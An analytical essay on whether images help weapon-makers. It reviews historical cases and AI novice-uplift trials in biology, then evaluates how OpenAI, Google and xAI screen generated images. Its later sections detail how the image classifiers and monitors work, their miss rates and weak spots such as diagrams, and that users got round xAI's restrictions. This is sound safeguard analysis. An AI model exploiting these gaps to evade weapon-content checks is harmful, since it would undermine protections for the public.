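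Officials have sometimes been as cautious about reading lists as about designs. When the Department of Energy released the Nth Country report, it removed the names of the publications the physicists had consulted, all of them unclassified. Presumably its reviewers thought that knowing which public sources to read would save a weapon-maker time. That judgement would be just as reasonable if none of the publications contained a picture.

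### How much a record of failures can prove

These cases make it very hard to believe that drawings are most of what a weapon-maker needs. They are much weaker evidence against a modest benefit, because most attempts would fail with or without drawings. To use invented numbers, if a group's chance of success were 1% without drawings and 2% with them, ten groups with drawings would all fail 82% of the time, compared with 90% if drawings made no difference. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that drawings double the chance of success or make no difference would, after seeing all ten groups fail, be only about 53% confident that they make no difference.

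If drawings raised a group's chance of success to 50%, ten groups with drawings would all fail only about once in a thousand times, so ten failures would be strong evidence against an effect that large. Far fewer than ten well-documented groups have had drawings and seriously tried to use them, so the historical record can rule out only large effects.

The documented cases are also not a fair sample. States that build weapons have good reason to hide what they copied, so drawings may have contributed to successes that outsiders credit to domestic science. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*, for example, mentions blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates, and other customers of his network whose identities remained unknown. Even Libya's failed programme was more advanced and had run for longer than outside intelligence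 agencies had imagined, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

For terrorist groups, the bias is probably the reverse, with known cases making documents look more useful than they are. A successful attack is hard to miss, whereas a group that studies some diagrams, makes no progress and gives up may never be noticed. After Aum's attacks, several public figures predicted mass-casualty terrorism with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those forecasts roughly 25 years later, when no attack on the predicted scale had occurred.

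That is somewhat reassuring, but serious attempts are rare. Bleek counts only two known efforts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them as an aerosol, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people, and the FBI attributed them to a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who would have had the training that Aum lacked. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

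Even a complete list of attempts would not show how much drawings helped. To measure that effect, a historian would need two groups with the same written information, materials and skills, only one of which had drawings. Libya and Pakistan may have had the same drawings but differed in nearly everything else. Aum's chemical and biological teams belonged to one organisation but had different tasks and training. In the Progressive case, the government objected to passages of text, and the Nth Country physicists had no comparison team working from a blueprint.

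## What trials of AI help in the laboratory show about images

Researchers can measure the effect of help by giving it to one group of novices but not another and comparing the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks. The tasks used low-risk materials and together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

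An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could search the web, but only the AI group could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Participants worked alone, without protocols or training in technique. The models ran without safety classifiers (separate models that check whether a request or output breaks a policy), so blocking by classifiers can't explain the results.

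Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later Bayesian analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

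This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, at least for the models of mid-2025, and weak evidence for a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

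The trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it can't isolate the effect of images. The AI group could ask for written advice and send the models pictures, and both groups could watch videos and search for images on the web.

### Photographs and video in the trial

About 60% of the AI group uploaded at least one image for a model to analyse. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the group's AI use. Hong and colleagues don't separate photographs of laboratory work from screenshots and other pictures, and they don't report whether anyone asked the models to draw something.

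People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. The odds ratio was 0.95 for each standard deviation of extra uploads, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.52. Applied to the AI group's 69% success rate, that interval corresponds to success rates from about 57% to 77%. The data are therefore compatible with uploading images helping, hindering or making no difference.

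Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because participants chose when to send a picture. In an invented example, people whose work is going well never send photographs and succeed 80% of the time. People in trouble always send them, which raises their chance of success from 50% to 60%. The people who send photographs succeed less often than those who don't, even though the photographs help them. If the most diligent participants sent the most photographs, the comparison could instead overstate the benefit.

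The trial gives more support to video. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's votes may have been split among several models, so YouTube may not have beaten AI as a whole. Still, people with free access to the best models of the time kept watching videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey hands-on technique better than written exchanges do. That fits Höffler and Leutner's meta-analysis, which found a larger advantage for video when people were learning physical skills, though that figure came from only two studies.

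YouTube's popularity supports the idea that video conveys something text leaves out, but it also means that novices already have many videos to learn from without AI. An AI-made diagram would have to be better than a free video of a real person doing the work, which seems unlikely for common laboratory skills. A diagram might be more useful for an obscure subject, where videos are scarce, but image generators probably make more errors there too.

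### Vision and voice at Los Alamos

In 2024, OpenAI announced a study with the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory on how GPT-4o's vision and voice could help people with physical laboratory work. Los Alamos described it as the first laboratory test of multimodal frontier models, leading models that handle pictures or sound as well as text. Earlier experiments had used written tasks and text-only models.

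*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which seems to be the published study from this collaboration, tested AI help through text prompts. In the pilot, ten laboratory employees without bench experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the same kind of task in its summary of the work with OpenAI.

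On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had done so, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three and two, respectively. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. A one-person difference between groups of five is far too small to establish uplift, and image input could not have contributed to it.

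The researchers had dropped images while designing the study. They gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that worked with video, audio and text, expecting untrained people to prefer spoken and visual instructions. Most found it distracting and used the text instead. Some complained that it interrupted too often or that they struggled to give the camera a good view of the bench. It also repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

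These observations are some evidence against live visual help, since the researchers expected it to work and it didn't. But switching from the multimodal system to o1 changed the model as well as the format, so the improvement can't be attributed to text. The researchers also describe the pilot's interface as less refined than those of ordinary AI products, and they still expect vision, video and voice to be essential to an AI laboratory assistant for people with little skill.

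### Troubleshooting tests

AI models do much better on tests that require only an answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote test items that pair a picture with a question a novice might ask, such as how to interpret a reading on test equipment. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, human experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these items. Until recently, models gave far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, but in mid-2025 they beat the experts for the first time.

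Models passed experts on AISI's general troubleshooting questions about a year before they did so on the illustrated ones. This suggests that models were still weak at reading pictures of laboratory work after their general knowledge had caught up. AISI doesn't give scores for the illustrated questions with the pictures removed, which would show how much the models relied on the pictures. A knowledgeable model can sometimes guess the fault from the wording.

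Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each ten times on eight benchmarks. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions with images, but Justen used only its text-only part. The best score on that part more than quadrupled over the period, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists.

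That result makes the trial by Hong and colleagues more surprising, though it isn't evidence about image input. The 77 novices in the trial's AI group could use o3, which scored twice as high as the experts on virology questions. They had access to it for eight weeks, starting on the first day, but only four of them completed the core tasks.

Novices gain a lot from AI when the work stays on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give. The 4.16 and the 1.4 from the laboratory measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the benefit is lost in laboratory work.

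AISI reports a similar gain in planning. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts using the internet. The difference in success rates is a smaller multiple than the odds ratio. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

AISI also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates and no comparison with novices who lacked AI, so the size of the uplift can't be determined from it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier AI use had no significant link with success, but the estimate was in the same direction and very imprecise, so the two findings don't really conflict.

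### Why a right answer about a picture may not help

For example, a cyclist whose gears keep slipping has to notice that something is wrong, photograph the relevant part and ask an AI system about it. The system has to identify the fault. The cyclist then has to understand the advice and turn the right screw by the right amount.

A benchmark tests only whether the system identifies the fault. Suppose the cyclist has a 70% chance of noticing the problem and a 60% chance of taking a useful photograph, the system is right 80% of the time, and the cyclist has a 75% chance of understanding the advice and a 70% chance of carrying it out. Each figure assumes success so far. The chance that the exchange fixes the gears is

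0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 17.6%

A perfect system would raise the total only to about 22%. Raising the photographs' success rate from 60% to 90% could matter more, since it would bring the total to about 26%.

The person who writes a benchmark question chooses a picture that shows a fault and asks about it, steps that novices have to do themselves in practice. Many of a novice's photographs will show work that is going fine. A system that is good at naming faults may still raise false alarms about these, which a benchmark made up only of real faults can't detect. A novice who believes a false alarm may ruin a good result by trying to correct it.

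In a live exchange, unlike a single question, the system can also prompt the user to send another photograph or report whether its advice worked, so the benchmark score might understate the help available to a user who keeps trying. How often users get this extra help depends on whether they ask good follow-up questions and can recognise a bad answer, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to do either. During their trial, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

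Taking a usable photograph is itself a practical problem. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants used AI-generated instructions to assemble and troubleshoot household products. They often had to retake photographs because the camera was misaligned, a hand was in the way or the picture was out of focus. Some tools reported that an image was cut off but not how to fix it. Accuracy on the tasks stayed below 50%. Sighted people would have less trouble because they can see what is in the frame, but the volunteers at Los Alamos also struggled with the camera.

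There is still a clear demand for this kind of help. *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026) describes people with visual impairments who built simple assistive devices with a conversational AI that had no camera. They often asked "Did I place this right?", which it couldn't answer without seeing their work. A photograph can show the system a mistake that the user hasn't noticed and so can't describe, which is the best reason to think that image input could add something that text can't.

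### Camera-guided assembly

Two engineering projects from 2026 tried this kind of help on harmless tasks. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a workbench through an overhead camera. It checks which part the person has picked up, whether certain parts face the right way and whether the steps happen in order, then shows feedback on a screen.

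Delphin and colleagues had eight people assemble and take apart a pneumatic piston with full, partial or no guidance. Participants' hand movements scored better with full guidance on a combined measure of motion quality. However, the researchers detected no difference in how long people took or how many stages they failed, which matter more for uplift. With eight participants, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

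The system was also much more specialised than a chatbot. The researchers trained its detector on 942 images of the parts and tools because off-the-shelf detection models couldn't reliably distinguish similar pieces, such as the piston's front and rear covers. Someone making an unfamiliar object would have no such training set. Current general-purpose models may do better than those off-the-shelf detectors, but the study didn't test them.

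Research on motor learning has found that frequent feedback can improve performance during practice but leave people worse at the task once the feedback stops. Delphin and colleagues raise this as a further doubt, though they didn't test it. The effect would matter little to someone who keeps the assistant running throughout, and more to someone who practises with help and later works alone.

*ProcAgent* (2026) is closer to a general assistant. It uses a camera, a microphone and a speaker to guide people through a procedure, and each participant in its user study built a Lack coffee table with it. The study can show whether people manage to use the system. Because no group worked without the assistant, it can't show how many would have built the table anyway, and the earlier trolley experiment suggests that many would have.

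### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied only the pictures while keeping the rest of the AI help the same. A trial could do this by giving everyone the same language model and web access, then randomly assigning them to three groups. The first would get only written answers. The second would also get images that the system generates. The third could send photographs of their work but would get only written replies.

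The tasks could be harmless. Participants might solder a small radio, repair a mechanical clock and keep a sourdough starter alive for two weeks. A solder joint that looks sound can still make the radio fail, the clock depends on how its parts fit together, and participants must repeatedly judge the starter by sight and smell. Graders who don't know each participant's group would check whether the radio receives, the clock keeps time and the dough rises.

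The number of people needed depends on how many would succeed with text alone and how much the pictures add. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real), a standard formula gives the size of each group:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the completion rate with text alone, p₂ is the rate with images, and p̄ is the average of the two. Detecting a rise from 20% to 35% takes about 138 people per group, or 414 for all three. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% takes about 1,470 per group, or 4,410 in total. Comparing both image groups with the text group requires two tests, which makes a false positive more likely. A simple correction for this raises the group sizes to about 168 and 1,780.

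The larger trial would be impractical with tasks as long as those in Hong and colleagues' study. Their schedule gave each participant 156 hours in the laboratory, so 4,410 people would need almost 690,000 hours. Shorter tasks would reduce the hours, and easier tasks would reduce the number of participants. Detecting a 1.5-fold improvement, the same proportional rise as from 5% to 7.5%, takes about 290 people per group when 20% succeed with text alone, and fewer than 100 when 40% do.

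Pictures probably have a small effect on most tasks, so a trial of pictures needs tasks that a fair number of people can finish. This conflicts with advice from the Los Alamos pilot, which recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Those tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, so they suit a search for large effects.

A more useful recommendation from the pilot is to divide a task into segments, so that someone who fails at one stage can still attempt the next. Researchers could then measure the effect of pictures at each stage, even when participants fail early. They would still need to record completion, because doing better at the earlier stages doesn't always mean finishing more often. In one task in Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group was ahead at every stage except the last, and slightly fewer of its members finished.

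Adding a fourth group with both generated images and image input would allow everyone with generated images to be compared with everyone without them, and likewise for image input. If neither feature changes the value of the other, the trial could then detect a 15-point gain from each with about 280 to 320 people in total, instead of 414.

These sample sizes assume that everyone who is given image input uses it. Suppose it raises completion from 20% to 35% for people who use it, but only 60% of the group do, roughly the share who uploaded images in Hong and colleagues' trial. The group's completion rate would then be 29%, and detecting the difference would take about 360 people per group instead of 138. Researchers could require everyone to send a photograph at each stage to measure what image input can do when people use it, or leave the choice to participants to measure what they get from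 it in practice.

The researchers should also have experts grade every generated image for accuracy. Without those grades, a finding that images added nothing could mean that people don't benefit from good diagrams or that the system drew bad ones. If the diagrams were bad, readers could infer little from the result about a later generator that draws them correctly.

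## How providers screen images for weapon content

AI companies have to decide which images to block without the results of a trial like that. OpenAI says it checks a request before image generation begins, the text and pictures that go into the generator, and the finished picture before the user sees it. It says it also reviews accounts later for signs of misuse.

### The checks in order

To take a harmless example, a provider might allow pictures of clocks but forbid working drawings of their mechanisms. If someone asks for a drawing of the escape wheel with all its dimensions, a safety classifier can block the request before the generator starts. This check is quick, but it is based only on the request, so it has to predict what the picture would show. OpenAI used classifiers for this stage in Images 2.0 and describes the Images 2.5 version as policy checks run by language models.

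A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines everything that goes into the generator. It can interpret both text and pictures, and OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies. Checking pictures matters most for editing, because a request such as "Make these labels easier to read" is harmless for most pictures, and only the uploaded drawing shows that the labels belong to a forbidden mechanism. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it also analyses the uploaded picture and the request together to judge whether an edit is malicious.

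The same model also checks the finished picture, because a generator fills in details that the request left open. Even an innocent request for a workshop poster could produce a drawing with every dimension on it. If the model finds a violation at either stage, the user gets no picture.

Account review is slower. OpenAI uses human reviewers and reasoning models with strong biological knowledge to look for misuse, based partly on the image monitor's findings. It suspends some of the accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

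This review makes repeated misuse riskier than a single attempt. If the live checks had an independent 87.5% chance of flagging each violating image, someone who asked for three would have only a 0.2% chance of avoiding every flag. The true chance would be higher, since a check that misses one image will probably miss similar ones. The review also can't take back an image the user has already saved.

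### The biological image policy

After the expert review of Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy, which its monitor applies to all inputs and outputs. The precautions it kept for Images 2.5 also included an image-specific policy.

It makes sense for images to have their own rules, because a policy written for text doesn't settle when a set of arrows or a row of panels amounts to an instruction. But neither system card includes the policy's wording, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is. It might only stop the image generator from producing what ChatGPT would refuse to write, or it might also forbid drawings of things ChatGPT is willing to describe. The cards don't mention an equivalent image policy for chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's general checks may cover some of that material, but the company doesn't say so.

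For Images 2.0, OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images. It reports that the monitor's recall (the share of violating items it catches) and precision (the share of flagged items that violate the policy) were "comparable" to those of its system for screening text. It gives no figures for either system, though the sample was big enough to produce a useful estimate. If all 772 images violated the policy and the monitor caught 96% of them, the margin of error for recall would be about 1.4 percentage points.

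Measuring precision requires harmless images as well as violating ones, because a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on violating images alone. OpenAI describes the 772 images as falling "into this risk category", so it's unclear how many were harmless. For Images 2.5, OpenAI repeats the claim of comparable performance but doesn't give the size of the test set.

### How many violating images get through

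OpenAI does publish figures for all its policies combined. For Images 2.0, it wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, including those on violence and sexual content. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
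|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate a policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught only by the request check | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Attempts that ended safely | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The checks missed about three times as large a share of violating images in thinking mode, yet almost the same share of attempts ended safely. The share of attempts that end badly is the share that produce a violating image multiplied by the share of those that the checks miss:

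Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.9%

Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.8%

OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe images, so the checks had fewer violating images to catch. The training probably removed the most blatant ones, and the rest may have been harder to recognise. That would explain the lower recall, though OpenAI doesn't test this.

The 99% figures are a poor measure of the checks because they describe the whole product under attack. A generator that drew something harmless 99% of the time would score 99% with no checks at all. The 96.1% and 87.5% figures show what happens once the generator has drawn something forbidden.

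The second check added nearly as much as it would have if the two checks had failed independently. In standard mode, the request check alone would have caught 529 violating images, and the image check caught 469 of those. If the two had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 images. They missed 27 in common, so some images were hard for both. In thinking mode, we would expect 56 shared misses with independent failures, and there were 58.

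All of these rates depend on the AI grader. If the grader and the monitor both miss a violation, the image counts as safe and is left out of the calculation. This is probably a small problem for nudity, but it could be a large one for technical diagrams, where the grader may need specialist knowledge to recognise a violation.

OpenAI reports that users saw an unsafe image after 1.09% of prompts to Sunburst and 1.41% of prompts to Flare, the two versions of Images 2.5, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of the differences was statistically significant. Images 2.0 had let through about 0.9% in April. The September prompts were probably harder, or the test differed in some other way, so the rise to 1.64% isn't good evidence that the older system got worse.

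None of these figures are about biology. The September results cover nine policy areas, none of them weapons or biology. The closest is "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", and OpenAI doesn't specify whether it includes any weapon instructions.

Wrongdoing looks harder to screen than most categories. The system blocked 89.1% of Sunburst's sexual-content prompts as unsafe and let unsafe results through for 0.52%, so it stopped about 99% of the unsafe results. For wrongdoing, it blocked 10.2% and let them through for 2.86%, so it stopped only about 78%. These percentages are consistent with just 245 wrongdoing prompts, with 25 blocked and 7 let through, which would give the 78% a margin of about 14 points either way. This is weak evidence that classifiers recognise nudity more easily than harmful information.

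### Why diagrams are hard to classify

For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI built a classifier to detect racy images, which can be recognised by their appearance. Even so, OpenAI reported two difficulties, and both apply even more strongly to weapon diagrams.

OpenAI had trouble getting correct labels for the images used to train its classifier for racy images. It first ran a text moderation tool on the prompts and labelled an image unsafe if the tool flagged its prompt. But unsafe prompts often produced safe images, so many labels were wrong. OpenAI then used a Microsoft service to score the images themselves, and had people check 1,024 of them to decide which scores should count as racy. The cleaner labels and better training settings cut false positives on one test from 22.3% to 9.6%, while the share of racy images caught fell from 88.9% to 87.4%.

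Weapon diagrams are harder to label correctly than racy pictures. An ordinary reviewer can tell whether a picture is racy, but it may take a specialist to tell whether a technical drawing contains usable instructions, and specialists can't check hundreds of thousands of images. Labeling images by the requests that produced them is even less reliable for weapon diagrams, because a generator may respond to a dangerous request with a useless drawing.

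The other difficulty was that some images were harmless except for one small area. The original classifier caught one of 64 racy images, many of which were of this kind. OpenAI made new training examples by pasting racy pictures over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It also pasted harmless pictures over the same areas so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to spot pasting. With these examples, cleaner labels and a method that checked three overlapping parts of each image, the classifier caught 50 of the 64.

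A diagram's usefulness can depend on a single number. For example, two drawings of a clock's escape wheel might be identical except that one is labeled 30 teeth and the other 13, and only the first would keep time in that clock. A classifier that scores overall appearance would rate both drawings almost the same. To tell which drawing is correct, it would have to read the label, identify the part it refers to and compare the number with the correct value.

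A provider can avoid the last of these by ignoring correctness and blocking anything that looks like forbidden instructions. This policy is easier to enforce, and a novice can't rely on a wrong drawing anyway. But it also blocks many pictures that could not help anyone make a weapon, including simplified ones for teaching. Blocking only correct instructions would spare more of these pictures, but the checker would miss correct instructions that it didn't know enough to recognize. OpenAI says it has moved its evaluations from matching images to categories towards judging the real risk of a harmful output, which suggests that correctness now matters more.

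The newer monitor is also better suited to diagrams than the 2023 classifier. That classifier reduced each image to general features, and a small model calculated a score from them. A reasoning model that handles text and images can read a diagram's labels and compare them with a written policy. OpenAI's claim that such a model performs about as well on images as on text is plausible, particularly when most of the dangerous content is writing. The claim would be more informative if OpenAI reported separate results for pages of text and for drawings with few words.

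### False alarms when violations are rare

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Assume that users generate 10 million images, of which 100 violate a weapons policy, and that the classifier catches 96% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images. It catches 96 of the 100. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless images, so its precision is

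96 / (96 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Roughly 99 of every 100 flagged images would be harmless. No provider has published the real number of violating images, and the 96% is an assumption that is close to OpenAI's result across all policies.

The same classifier can have much higher precision on a test set. If it ran on 500 violating images and 500 harmless ones, it would catch 480 of the violating images and wrongly flag at most one harmless image, for a precision of about 99.9%. A provider could therefore truthfully report excellent precision for a system whose flags are nearly all wrong in everyday use. The false-positive rate on ordinary images would be more useful to publish, because it doesn't depend on how many violating images the testers included.

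The false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 for half of the flags in the example to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes a very large sample of harmless images. A test set of 772 images would usually produce no false alarms.

*xAI launches Grok Imagine 1.0 with 10-second 720p video generation* (Sims, 2026) reports xAI's claim that users of its generator made about 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, or more than 41 million a day. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those videos would raise over 1.2 million false alarms a month, too many for people to review one by one.

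### What blocking costs teachers and researchers

A classifier for biological weapons will mostly flag pictures of microbes, laboratory equipment and chemical structures, which come largely from teachers, students and researchers. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore not negligible for these groups, though it would be if the errors fell evenly on all users.

Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million images are legitimate biology and chemistry diagrams, and these diagrams account for 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms (again, assumed figures). The provider would then block 16% of those diagrams while truthfully reporting that it blocks only 0.1% of harmless images. A lecturer preparing ten figures for a course on infectious disease could expect to have one or two blocked. A lecturer on laboratory safety or the history of biological weapons would probably have a much higher share blocked.

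Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card reports how often the system blocks harmless requests. OpenAI tested only prompts meant to break its rules, so its published results would look just as good if the system also blocked many harmless requests, such as those for biology lessons. There is no sign that it does, but without that figure, readers can't weigh the policy's benefit against the legitimate uses it prevents.

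Reviewing images in stages can considerably reduce both wrongful blocks and human review time. Suppose a slower, more capable model examines only the 10,096 images flagged in the example. If it confirms 95% of the real violations and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, 91 violations and 100 harmless images remain, and precision rises from about 1% to 48%. If science diagrams still make up 80% of the false alarms, the number blocked falls from 8,000 to 80, or 0.16% of all legitimate science diagrams. At five minutes per image, people could review the remaining 191 images in about 16 hours, compared with 841 hours for all 10,096.

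Overall recall falls from 96% to about 91%, because the second model dismisses a few real violations. The gain in precision would also be smaller in practice, because when the first model wrongly flags a picture, the second is likely to flag it too. Adding stages works best when the later ones use information that the first did not, such as the rest of the conversation or a specialist's knowledge.

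A provider can also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. OpenAI blocks an image as soon as its monitor flags it, but suspends accounts only in some cases and after finding a pattern. A lecturer whose diagram triggers a false alarm therefore loses only the diagram. This approach is sensible because a dangerous image has to be stopped before it reaches the user, while a decision about an account can usually wait for human review.

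Redirecting a request can inconvenience an honest user less than refusing it. In the September test, 75% to 79% of the prompts produced a safe picture instead of a blocked one. A general illustration of how a disease spreads may be all a lecturer needs, but a researcher who needs a specific detail will be no better off than with a refusal, and may not realise that the generator left the detail out on purpose.

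Better classifiers can also reduce false alarms without letting many more violations through. In its work on DALL·E 3, OpenAI more than halved the false-positive rate with very little loss of recall, mainly by correcting bad labels. Paying specialists to label more harmless biology diagrams might similarly reduce false alarms under the weapons policy.

### Google and xAI

Google's image policy is broader and less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists six kinds of content that its safety policies aim to prevent, including dangerous content such as "instructing in activities that could cause real-world harm". That wording covers weapon instructions in any format, but the model card doesn't describe a separate policy for biological diagrams.

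The same card lists safeguards including safety filtering, filtering the training data, and training the model to follow the policies. Google DeepMind lists the same safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro Image. Neither card gives the share of violating images the filters catch or the share of harmless images they block, so Google's results can't be compared with OpenAI's.

Google publishes some safety scores for its language models, but as changes from an earlier model, which don't show how often the new model fails. An improvement of two percentage points could be a rise from 70% to 72% or from 97% to 99%, and the second would cut the number of failures by two-thirds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model scored better on safety than its predecessor and says that unjustified refusals remain low. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* adds that staff reviewed the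 losses in its automated tests by hand and found them overwhelmingly to be false positives or not egregious. The false positives show that automated graders make mistakes, which matters because OpenAI's image results rely on one.

Video may matter more than still pictures for teaching physical skills. Google DeepMind's model card for its video generator, *Gemini Omni Flash*, describes "advanced production filters" and an invisible watermark called SynthID. The watermark helps people identify a video as AI-made, but it doesn't make dangerous content less useful. The card includes no weapons evaluation or blocking rates.

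Google has strengthened the safeguards on its general models. It added protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*. For Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, Google uses several kinds of classifier while the model is running, monitors use after launch and acts against accounts, according to the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how much weapon-related misuse the safeguards cover and how well they withstand attack.

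What Google inferred about its image generators from Gemini 3.1 Pro would not apply to a generator built on Argon. thezvi quotes Google as saying it cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, approaches the first critical capability level for biological information. A generator built on Argon would need either its own test or safeguards designed for the worst case, as OpenAI's are.

xAI's published commitments on weapons concern its chat models. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards to refuse requests that lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the later model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack, and that outside testers concentrated on catastrophic risks. Those results would carry over to images only if xAI applies the same safeguards to its image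 generator.

xAI's image generator became better suited to diagrams in August 2026, when the company launched Imagine Image 2.0. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) describes the new version as offering precise editing and better text rendering. These features, useful for ordinary images such as posters, also make a diagram's labels more legible and its mistakes easier to correct.

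The image restrictions xAI announced in January 2026 covered sexualised pictures of real people, according to *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash* (Agarwal, 2026). xAI also limited image creation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, saying this would help it identify people who misuse the tool. The same measure could help with weapon-related requests, because reviewing accounts is more useful when a company can link an account to a person. Sims reports that many users got round the restrictions on sexualised images, which is a good reason to ask every provider for measured blocking rates as well as policies.

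### Microsoft, Meta and open-weight models

Microsoft is now among the leading makers of image generators. 24tv.ua's *Нове покоління Nano Banana усуває найбільшу проблему* ranks its MAI-Image-2.6 just behind OpenAI's Images 2.5. To compare Microsoft or Meta with OpenAI on weapon content, readers would need to know the share of violating diagrams each company catches, the share of harmless science diagrams it blocks, and the number of images behind each estimate. OpenAI's cards don't provide either share, so the other companies don't yet have a benchmark to meet.

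Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't check the requests or the finished pictures and has no accounts to review. The developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse, but it can't update those safeguards in copies that people already have. A company that hosts the model as an online service can add its own checks.

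This limits what any one provider can achieve by screening. The value of OpenAI's biological policy depends partly on how accurate other companies' generators are, and will fall if open models catch up.

Hosts and small companies that can't build their own monitors may rely on public moderation tools. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that judges content against policies the operator supplies, which could cover weapon instructions. But OpenAI tested it on classifying text, and trained it without any additional biological data. To use it on a diagram, an operator would first need other software to extract the words. That could work well for a page of instructions saved as a picture, but it would work badly for a drawing whose meaning lies in its shapes and arrows, because the moderation model would receive only the labels.
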